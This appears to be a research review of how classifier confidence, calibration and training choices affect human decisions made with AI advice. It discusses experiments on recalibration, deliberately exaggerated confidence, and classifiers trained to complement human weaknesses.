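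A classifier can be perfectly aligned in this sense even if its uncertainty doesn't match people's. For example, it could give "cat" a probability of either 99% or 1% for every photo and be right 99% of the time, whatever the person deciding thinks, even if people find all the photos hard to identify.

Copying human doubt, however, can cause misalignment. Suppose one breed of dog looks like a cat when blurred. In one set of blurred photos, 90% of people answer "cat", but only 20% of the photos show cats. In another set, 60% of people answer "cat", and 60% of the photos show cats. A classifier that matches the human label distribution gives "cat" 0.90 on the first set and 0.60 on the second. For a person who is equally sure about both sets, the chance of a cat falls from 60% to 20% as the classifier's confidence rises from 0.60 to 0.90.

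Alignment doesn't guarantee useful advice. A classifier that gives every photo a 50% chance of showing a cat is perfectly aligned with any reader whose own confidence tends to rise with the actual chance, but its advice is useless because it is the same for every photo.

### Recalibrating for the person's own confidence

Multicalibration means calibration within each of several groups of cases, not only on average. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez prove that it ensures alignment if cases are grouped by the person's own confidence. When calibration is perfect, a number of 70% means a 70% chance of the outcome in every group, so a higher number always means a higher chance, however confident the person is.

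In the example, the system would ask how worried the doctor is. It would then replace the 60% with 80% for a less worried doctor and 40% for a more worried one, and the 15% with 10% or 30%. A doctor who operates whenever the new number is above 50% makes all 240 right decisions.

This is a merging rule: the new number already includes the doctor's opinion, so the doctor should follow it without adjusting it. A worried doctor who sees 40% and raises it because of that worry counts the worry twice. The method also needs past cases that record the person's confidence and the true outcome, with enough cases for every combination of the person's and the machine's confidence.

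Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez tested whether alignment matters in practice by analysing 15,063 answers from 471 people on four yes-or-no tasks: judging the period of a painting, the city in a photo, whether a comment was sarcastic and whether someone earned over $50,000 a year. At every level of initial confidence, people's confidence rose more when the machine's confidence was higher, which supports the assumption that they are rational in this sense.

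Advice improved people's answers on all four tasks, but advised people scored higher than the machine's own confidence only on the cities task, where alignment was best. The other tasks fit the theory less neatly. On the income task, where alignment was by far the worst, advised people scored 79.9%, almost the same as the machine's 80.0%. (The score is the chance that a randomly chosen "yes" case gets higher confidence than a randomly chosen "no" case.) On the paintings task, where alignment was much better, they scored 82.0% to the machine's 86.7%. The four tasks differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of alignment, and Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez call for an experiment that varies it within one task.

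### The card game

In *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making*, Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2025) recruited 703 people to play a game with 24 rounds. In each round, a player saw 21 of the 65 red and black cards in a pile. The game then drew a card at random from the pile, and the player guessed its colour and stated their confidence that it was red. After seeing the machine's confidence that the card was red, they could change both answers. A correct final guess won a point, a wrong one lost a point, and each point was worth £0.12 at the end.

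The machine was calibrated by design. For example, it might give red a confidence of 46% for two piles of 65 cards, one with 40 red cards and the other with 20. These piles hold an average of 30 red cards, which is 46% of 65.

The researchers varied the alignment by changing which cards players saw. One group saw a fair sample. A second group saw extra red cards from the redder pile and extra black cards from the other, which exaggerated the difference between the two. A third group saw the opposite, so the redder pile often looked less red. Players in that group tended to be more confident in red when red was less likely, which violates alignment.

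A fourth group saw cards chosen in the same misleading way, but with recalibrated machine confidence. The researchers had collected games from 302 other people, sorted the games into four levels by the player's initial confidence, and split each level into five equal bins by the machine's confidence. The recalibrated confidence shown to the fourth group was the average share of red cards in the matching bin.

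| Group | Players | Average alignment error | Maximum alignment error | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair sample | 99 | 0.0003 | 0.06 | 0.055 |
| Exaggerated difference | 100 | 0.0007 | 0.10 | 0.090 |
| Misleading sample | 102 | 0.0069 | 0.20 | 0.036 |
| Misleading sample, recalibrated | 100 | 0.0024 | 0.12 | 0.033 |

The third group had the worst alignment but better calibration than the first two, so calibration error alone would have made its machine look like the better adviser.

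The researchers counted how often players' final guess was the best possible one, the more common colour in the pile. They analysed rounds that began with a good guess separately from rounds that began with a bad one, because the groups differed in how often the cards misled them. After a bad first guess, players in the two better-aligned groups ended with the best guess at least 15 percentage points more often than players in the third group. The odds that this difference was real were over 100 to 1.

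Recalibration helped much less, raising the rate by about 0.02 after both good and bad first guesses. The odds were over 100 to 1 after good guesses but only 2.6 to 1 after bad ones.

The smaller figure better estimates what a developer could gain by changing the machine's confidence, because the third and fourth groups saw the same kind of cards and differed only in the confidence the machine showed them, whereas the first three groups saw different evidence. Recalibration removed only part of the misalignment, so better recalibration might produce a larger gain.

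The large difference also probably has little to do with the theorem, because the best score a rational player could reach was almost the same in every group. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez point out that players in the better-aligned groups disagreed with the machine more often, which gave it more chances to correct them. The machine can't correct a player when both favour the same wrong colour, however well aligned its confidence is.

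### Deliberately overconfident advice

In one set of experiments, exaggerating the machine's confidence improved people's decisions. Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022), in *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*, used the same kinds of tasks as the analysis above, on paintings, cities, sarcasm and incomes. People marked an answer on a sliding scale, saw the advice on the same scale and could then move their marker. In a first round of data collection, they changed their answer only about half the time. The researchers trained a model to predict when people would move and how far, and used it to find the most helpful way to distort the advice. If $p$ is the original confidence in the recommended answer, the new confidence $p'$ satisfies

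$$\ln\frac{p'}{1-p'} = \alpha \ln\frac{p}{1-p} + \beta$$

When $\alpha$ and $\beta$ both equal 1, for example, a confidence of 60% becomes 80% and 90% becomes 96%. The recommended answer never changes. $\alpha$ works like an inverse temperature, and $\beta$ raises even the weakest advice to a noticeable level.

New participants saw either the original advice or the exaggerated version. Exaggeration improved final accuracy on nearly all the tasks. In a repeat with British participants, it raised accuracy by 8.5 percentage points on paintings and 1.7 on cities. Stanford HAI's *"Worse" AI Counterintuitively Enhances Human Decision Making and Performance* (2022), an account of the research, reports that people tended to ignore advice when its confidence was 60% to 70% and changed their answers far more often when its confidence was 80% to 90%.

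The experiment is relevant to human-like doubt because the "AI" advice was an average of answers from earlier participants who worked without help, not the output of a trained classifier. The original advice therefore already had low confidence on the questions that people found hard. It was fairly well calibrated, with a calibration error of 0.074. In effect, people did worse with advice that reflected human doubt than with a more confident version of the same advice.

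But the advice was right on 78% to 90% of the questions, compared with 64% to 73% for unaided people in the first round, so almost anything that made people follow it more often would have helped. If the advice had been less accurate than the people using it, exaggerating its confidence would have done harm. Participants also never learned which answers were right, so they could not discover the exaggeration and discount it. Vodrahalli and colleagues acknowledge that their method can mislead users and say it is not ready for practical use.

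People sometimes ignore good advice for reasons other than low stated confidence. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants knew that the AI had been right about 76% of the time, but they were right only 49.8% of the time after seeing its answers. A gentler alternative to exaggerating the machine's confidence is to correct for the way people misread probabilities. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025) reports better decisions after adjusting a calibrated model's confidence according to prospect theory, a psychological account of how people weigh risks.

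### Confidence that separates right answers from wrong ones

To choose between their own answer and the machine's, a person needs to know which of the machine's answers are wrong. *Beyond Accuracy* (Li and Steyvers, 2025) measures how well the machine's confidence distinguishes correct answers from wrong ones. The measure is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. It is 0.5 if confidence doesn't help to tell them apart and 1 if it separates them perfectly.

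They asked 110 people to watch animations of moving dots in four colours and name the most common colour. People first answered alone, then saw the machine's answer and confidence, and could change their answer. They learned the right answer after each of the 100 trials. Each person worked with one of five machines. The last column of the table gives the accuracy that Li and Steyvers' theory predicts for someone who is right 55% of the time, is always 55% sure and uses the machine's confidence perfectly.

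| Machine's accuracy | Separation | People before advice | People after advice | Theory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 66% | 0.50 | 57% | 67% | 66% |
| 66% | 0.76 | 55% | 69% | 71% |
| 66% | 0.89 | 53% | 73% | 76% |
| 66% | 0.99 | 53% | 78% | 82% |
| 55% | 0.99 | 57% | 78% | 77% |

Better separation raised people's accuracy by as much as 11 points without making the machine more accurate. The machine in the last row was the least accurate, but it helped people more than the first three did. People came fairly close to the ideal, so they can use confidence well if it is informative and they get feedback.

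This result is encouraging for a classifier trained to match human uncertainty only if the classifier is less confident when it is wrong. Peterson and colleagues found that training on soft labels mostly lowered confidence on wrong answers, but Khurana and colleagues' soft-label model was worse at identifying which comments it could safely classify without human help.

Even confidence that perfectly separates the machine's right answers from its wrong ones is less useful if the person and machine fail on the same cases. Suppose the machine is right 55% of the time and its confidence shows exactly when. If the person is right on 55% of the remaining cases, the pair is right about 80% of the time (0.55 + 0.45 × 0.55). If the person is right on only 30% of them, the pair is right about 69% of the time. Li and Steyvers' theory leaves this out because it assumes that a person with a given confidence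 is equally likely to be right whether or not the machine is.

### When the reader and the machine are unsure together

There is some evidence that a machine's advice makes little difference when its confidence is low on the same cases that people are unsure about. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, found that showing people the machine's confidence helped them trust it at the right times but did not make their decisions more accurate. They suggest that the machine's uncertainty was correlated with people's. People mostly agreed already with the machine's high-confidence predictions, and the cases where its confidence was low were hard for people too, so their own answers were no better. Training a classifier to do well on the cases where people feel unsure might break this pattern.

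Advice can still help when the model shares people's doubt. If the truth about photos like the blurred one follows the same 60/30/10 split as people's answers, a reader who sees only the pixels would do better to follow model A's "cat, 60%", which is also why handing such a photo to that reader adds errors. But the 40% of readers who first chose "dog" or "frog" would have to change their answer, and people tend to ignore advice at this level of confidence. Model B's "cat, 95%" would probably persuade more of them, though that confidence would be far too high for these photos.

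Low confidence is most useful to readers who have information the machine lacks. For example, someone who has seen the sharp original and knows that it shows a dog should keep that answer, and "cat, 60%" makes this easier than "cat, 95%". But a classifier that has learned where the labelling crowd was unsure can't detect whether a particular reader has such information.

### What advice does to people's own doubt

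Displaying the AI's confidence can also change how sure people are of their own answers. *As Confidence Aligns* (2025) found that people's confidence in their own answers moved towards the AI's. When their calibration worsened, it was usually because they became more overconfident, and they then adopted fewer of the AI's correct predictions. In *Are You Really Sure?*, Ma, Shi and colleagues (2024) helped people judge their own confidence better, which improved their decisions with AI. It made them less likely to reject good advice, but no less likely to accept bad advice.

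If people's confidence moves towards the machine's, showing them a machine's human-like uncertainty could reduce their overconfidence. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) supports this with a preregistered experiment on 300 novices. Participants estimated the probability that images of white blood cells showed cancerous cells, practised with a classifier that was right 94% of the time, and then worked without it. The classifier was trained on skilled annotators' probability judgements, so its confidence was lower than its accuracy justified. One group saw this lower confidence, another saw confidence calibrated to the classifier's accuracy, and a third saw only its answers.

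Calibration error, measured as a component of the Brier score, fell from 0.063 to 0.041 in the first group and barely changed in the other two. Accuracy rose by 3 to 4 points in all three groups, with no clear difference between them.

People therefore became better at judging their own certainty later, but their answers did not become more accurate. The improvement may not have depended on human doubt about particular cells. Much of it could have come from people using less extreme probabilities overall, which they might learn just as well from a classifier with an ordinary high temperature. The experiment had no group that used such a classifier for comparison.

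Advice can also stop people from admitting that they don't know. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) ran five experiments with 3,132 people. They asked each person six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and always let them decline to answer. In one experiment, participants declined 44% of the time without AI and 3% when they could ask a language model. The researchers had chosen questions that this model nearly always got wrong. Across the experiments without financial stakes, accuracy fell from 27.5% to 9.2% with AI. In the one experiment that measured confidence, average confidence without stakes rose from 30 to 76 out of 100 with AI.

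Financial incentives helped only a little in another experiment, where people gained $0.10 for a right answer, lost $0.10 for a wrong one and got nothing for declining to answer. They declined 41% of the time without AI and 8% with it. Based on the reported rates, those without AI lost an average of about half a cent per question, and those with AI lost about six cents. The effect was just as strong when people saw the AI's advice without asking for it.

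Marcoccia and colleagues argue that people can't have been sensibly relying on a good tool, because the advice was wrong. That conclusion is too strong, because participants didn't know the questions had been chosen to make the model fail. Someone who had usually found such models right could reasonably expect to do better by answering. Under the payment scheme, following advice pays whenever it is right more than half the time, so the same fall in "I don't know" answers would have earned people money with a reliable adviser. The researchers acknowledge that they haven't tested whether these answers fall as much when advice is usually correct. They also didn't vary the confidence of the advice, so we don't know whether marking an answer "60%" would have led more people to say they didn't know.

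## Training a classifier to cover for human weaknesses instead

Data on human confusion show where people tend to go wrong. A developer can use these data to train a classifier to be strongest on the photos people find hard, rather than to be unsure about them. The classifier may then get worse on photos people find easy, but the developer accepts this because they expect the person to do well on those photos.

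### Accuracy that counts only if the person accepts the advice

Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2020), in *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?*, studied a person who sees the machine's answer and confidence, and then either accepts the answer or solves the case alone. A right decision earns 1 point and a wrong one loses $\beta$ points. Solving the case costs another $\lambda$ points in time and effort. If the person is right with probability $a$ and trusts the machine's confidence, accepting is the better choice when that confidence is at least

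$$a - \frac{\lambda}{1+\beta}$$

Suppose the person never errs, a mistake loses 1 point, and solving a case takes half a point off the score. The threshold is then 0.75. Solving a case always earns a net 0.5, while accepting an answer that is right 95% of the time earns 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90 on average. The table compares two invented classifiers, both calibrated to outcomes, on 100 cases.

| | Cases with 95% confidence | Remaining cases | Accuracy alone | Points for the team |
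|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier C | 50 | 50 with 70% confidence | 82.5% | 45 + 25 = 70 |
| Classifier D | 70 | 30 with 50% confidence | 81.5% | 63 + 15 = 78 |

Classifier D is slightly less accurate on its own, but a person and D together make better decisions. The person solves D's low-confidence cases anyway, so its extra errors on those cases don't reduce the team's accuracy.

Bansal and colleagues trained classifiers to maximise an expected team score of this kind on two synthetic datasets and four real ones, which covered credit, reoffending and deaths in hospital. In twelve comparisons with ordinary training, the expected score changed by between −0.03 and +0.10 points per decision, and the classifier's own accuracy usually fell. However, the expected score relies on the classifier's own probabilities, and the points the decisions would actually have earned fell in all eight comparisons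 on real data. For a linear model of hospital deaths, the expected score rose from 0.69 to 0.76 while the actual score fell from 0.80 to 0.77.

Bansal and colleagues put this down to a general mismatch between the measures used in training and in evaluation. There seems to be a more specific cause, which is that their training score rewards overconfidence. With two classes and $\beta = 1$, an accepted answer that has confidence $c$ and is right with probability $q$ gets an average training score of

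$$(2c - 1)(2q - 1)$$

This score rises with $c$ whenever $q$ is above one half. An answer that is right 90% of the time scores 0.64 at confidence 0.90 and 0.80 at confidence 1, although the person accepts it and earns 0.80 either way. Baan and colleagues' distance measure has the same flaw when each item has a single label.

A better training score might not have improved the results much further. The researchers also searched exhaustively for the linear classifier with the highest real score, using only two features per dataset. On the four real datasets, its score differed from that of ordinary training by −0.016 to +0.007 points. The example of classifiers C and D is still sound, but a simple model could make few such trades on these datasets.

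These experiments used a simulated person rather than real participants. The simulated person was equally accurate on every case, so the method can favour cases where the person will listen, but not cases where the person is less accurate.

### Giving more weight to cases where people feel unsure

Bryan Wilder and others had already proposed using human weaknesses directly. Zhang, Wells and Carneiro (2023), in *Learning to Complement with Multiple Humans (LECOMH)*, describe that method as optimising the AI only on tasks that people find challenging. Mahmood, Lu and Yin, in *Designing Behavior-Aware AI to Improve the Human-AI Team Performance*, published in 2024, use a more gradual version based on self-confidence. They assume that a person keeps their own answer if their confidence in it, $C$, is above some threshold, and otherwise adopts the machine's. The threshold varies between people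 and from moment to moment. The best weight for a training case is then the chance that the person will adopt the machine's answer:

$$w = 1 - F(C)$$

where $F(C)$ is the chance that the threshold is below $C$. If thresholds are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the weight is simply $1 - C$.

Suppose people's average confidence is 0.60 on the blurred photo and 0.98 on a clear one. The weights are 0.40 and 0.02, so the blurred photo counts 20 times as much in training and is one of the most important in the dataset. Its target is still the hard label "cat", so the weighting raises model B's confidence on this photo, whereas soft labels would lower it.

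The weight depends on how sure people are, not on how often they are right. If everyone is certain that a photo of a dog shows a cat, the photo's weight is zero. This is reasonable if people behave as assumed, because nobody would listen to a correction, but the method then doesn't train the classifier to correct people's most confident mistakes.

Mahmood and colleagues first tested the method on 100,000 invented college applicants. In most of these simulations, people judged a privileged majority well and an underprivileged minority badly. When the weights matched the distribution of thresholds, the weighting improved the team's accuracy for every distribution they tried. It usually improved accuracy even when the weights did not match. The weighting helped most when the ordinary classifier had the same strengths as the people, because otherwise the two already complemented each other. When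 people's confidence was a poor guide to their accuracy, weighting by confidence worked better than weighting by accuracy.

The researchers then ran an experiment with real people, using a set of photographs called WoofNette. It has five classes of easily recognised objects, such as churches and parachutes, and five dog breeds that most people struggle to tell apart. In a pilot study, people made 4,644 classifications of 500 training images, about nine per image. The researchers used the share of people who agreed with the majority as a proxy for self-confidence, and trained a neural network to predict it for the other images. In the main experiment, 130 people classified 18 images each with advice from either an ordinary network or a weighted one.

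| Images | People alone (pilot) | Ordinary network | Weighted network | People with ordinary network | People with weighted network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | 86% | 86% | 63% | 82% | 86% |
| Dogs | 46% | 61% | 71% | 55% | 64% |
| All | 66% | 73% | 67% | 68% | 75% |

The weighted network was worse overall, but people who used it did 7 points better. They gained most on the dogs and mostly ignored its bad advice about the objects. The paper reports the 4-point difference on objects as statistically insignificant in its text but significant in its table. A rough calculation that treats all the answers as independent gives a p-value of about 0.06, so the text is probably right, though the gain on dogs is much clearer.

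The experiment shows that a less accurate classifier can be a more useful adviser, but not that anyone should build this one for this task. Mahmood and colleagues stopped training both networks early, at a target accuracy of 65%, because fully trained networks would have been so accurate that people could have added little. Even then, people with the weighted network beat the ordinary network alone by only 2 points.

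### Two specialists and a routing rule

If a classifier gives poor answers about churches, people may stop trusting it before they get to the dogs. *Align When They Want, Complement When They Need!* (Amin, Yin and Khanna, 2026) includes this loss of trust in its model of behaviour. As before, people keep their own answer when they are sure. When they are unsure, they follow the machine with a probability equal to how often it agrees with them on the cases they are sure about.

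Suppose people are right 45% of the time when they are unsure. The table shows how three invented advisers would do on those cases.

| Adviser | Agreement where people are sure | Accuracy where people are unsure | Team's accuracy where people are unsure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeable | 95% | 60% | 59% |
| Corrective | 60% | 75% | 63% |
| Both | 95% | 75% | 73.5% |

People follow 60% of the corrective adviser's advice and rely on themselves for the rest, which gives 0.6 × 75% + 0.4 × 45% = 63%.

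It is difficult to get both qualities from a single model. Amin and colleagues analyse classifiers with one set of adjustable weights. They prove that, as such a model approaches the best possible agreement, each further gain in agreement reduces accuracy on the unsure cases by more, and this loss per gain grows without limit. The theorem requires that the two goals pull the weights in sufficiently opposite directions, which is plausible for a simple model that must draw one boundary for everything. A network large enough to recognise objects such as churches and terriers has less need to trade one goal against the other, so the theorem gives little reason to expect the same conflict in a large, fully trained network.

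Their solution is to train two specialists. The first learns to reproduce people's answers, with more weight on cases where people are sure. The second learns the true labels, with more weight on cases where people are unsure. For each new case, the person sees the more confident specialist's answer. This routing rule doesn't require information about how sure the person is. Amin and colleagues prove that it does almost as well as a rule that uses this information, under several conditions, including that the first specialist is always the more confident one where people are sure.

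They tested the system on WoofNette, again stopping the training of each network at roughly human accuracy.

| Adviser | Accuracy alone | Team's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 69.9% | 69.1% |
| Agreeing specialist | 61.7% | 60.7% |
| Correcting specialist | 61.0% | 70.0% |
| One network trained for the team | 65.0% | 70.9% |
| Two specialists with routing | 82.6% | 75.1% |

The people in this test were simulated. Amin and colleagues used the 4,644 pilot classifications to work out how often people confuse each pair of classes, and drew each simulated person's confidence threshold at random between 0.6 and 0.8. The simulated people decided whether to follow advice using the same formula that had motivated the design. The test can therefore show that the two networks do what they were built for, but not that real people would respond as the formula predicts.

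The earlier experiment gives some reason to think the formula overstates how much disagreement puts people off. If people had lost trust in the weighted network because of its mistakes on objects, they should have followed it less on dogs. But their accuracy on dogs rose from 46% to 64%, 72% of the way to the network's own 71%. With the ordinary network, they covered 60% of the corresponding distance. The comparison is rough, since the 46% comes from other people and other images, and people might need more than 18 images to lose trust. Still, the simulation shows a gain of less than 1 point from using the correcting specialist instead of the ordinary network, while real people gained 7 points from a similar specialist.

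The two specialists combined were also 7.5 points more accurate on their own than the team they advised, so an organisation free to choose would let them decide. Each specialist was about 61% accurate and the pair was 82.6% accurate, which suggests much of the benefit came from combining two half-trained networks with different strengths. A single ordinary network trained to the same 82.6% would have been a useful comparison, but the study didn't include one.

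### How much ordinary classifiers already cover

Special training is worthwhile only if an ordinary classifier leaves many human mistakes uncorrected. In Liu and colleagues' experiments on small photographs, which used no training for teamwork, one network was right on 85.0% of the images, one set of human labels was right on 81.9%, and at least one of the two was right on 95.8%. The network was therefore right on about 77% of the images that the people got wrong. The people were right on 72% of the images that the network got wrong, while a second network was right on only 49% of those images, although its overall accuracy was 90.0%.

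A perfect rule for choosing between the person and this network would thus have added nearly 11 points to the network's accuracy. The simple confidence threshold that Liu and colleagues tried fell well short. On this task, most of the correct answers were already available, and the harder problem was knowing whose answer to use. A better rejector or merging rule might achieve more than a classifier retrained to suit the person.

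The same study also suggests a limit on how well a classifier can cover for human weaknesses. Liu and colleagues found that human accuracy hardly varied with the networks' confidence, but that both people and networks did worse on images that people disagreed about more. Giving these images more weight in training can help only if they still contain information the network can learn from.

People's errors may also overlap with a machine's much more on other tasks. In *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, the correlation between the errors of people and of OpenAI's GPT-5 models was 0.96 for forecasts of world events and 0.22 for predictions of social science results. The higher figure is probably due in part to events nobody could have foreseen, which make every forecast wrong in the same direction. The overlap matters most when people don't know how good the machine is. A cautious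 rule for using the machine's advice can then guarantee an improvement if the errors tend to go in opposite directions, but if they tend to go in the same direction, a guarantee requires a more accurate machine or a less accurate person.

### Which tasks favour sharing doubt, and which favour covering for it

Covering for human weaknesses makes the most sense on tasks where people lack knowledge that the training labels contain. With dog breeds, for example, the photographs show enough to identify the breed and ImageNet supplies the correct names, which most people never learned. The same may be true of some medical scans, if a later biopsy reveals the answer and the scan contains signs that doctors tend to miss. Soft labels from the same doctors would teach the classifier to be unsure about these scans instead of making use of the biopsy results.

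The blurred photo is different because it lacks the detail that would show whether the animal is a cat. If 60% of such photos show cats, a classifier that sees only the pixels can't be right more than 60% of the time, however much weight they get in training. The extra weight would only take capacity away from other cases. The classifier should therefore have low confidence on these photos, whether the developer achieves that with human labels or by calibrating to outcomes.

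For tasks with no truth beyond human judgement, sharing doubt is clearly better. People split 50 to 50 on the sentence about the parachute, so there is no mistake to correct. Weighting would do harm, because it gives the most influence to the items on which people are most evenly split. A similar problem can arise when a truth exists but nobody has recorded it. Zhang and colleagues train without true labels by estimating a consensus from several people's labels and a classifier's predictions. Such a consensus can correct one careless annotator, but it will often repeat the mistakes that most people make, and a classifier meant to cover for people should catch those mistakes.

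Trust and predictability are also reasons to give a classifier human-like doubt. People can more easily guess when to check a machine if it struggles with the same cases as they do, and a machine that mislabels churches may look broken even if it is very good at identifying terriers. Bansal and colleagues argue that predictable performance can be worth a small loss of accuracy. The evidence for this benefit is indirect, because none of these experiments gave people a classifier trained on soft labels. The trust argument is also mainly a reason for the machine to agree with people where they are sure, which an accurate classifier will often do without learning their doubt.

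Covering for human weaknesses is riskier if the person may stop paying attention. In the WoofNette experiment, someone who accepted every answer would have been right 73% of the time with the ordinary network and 67% with the weighted one, and would have misidentified more than a third of the churches, parachutes and other objects that almost anyone can recognise.
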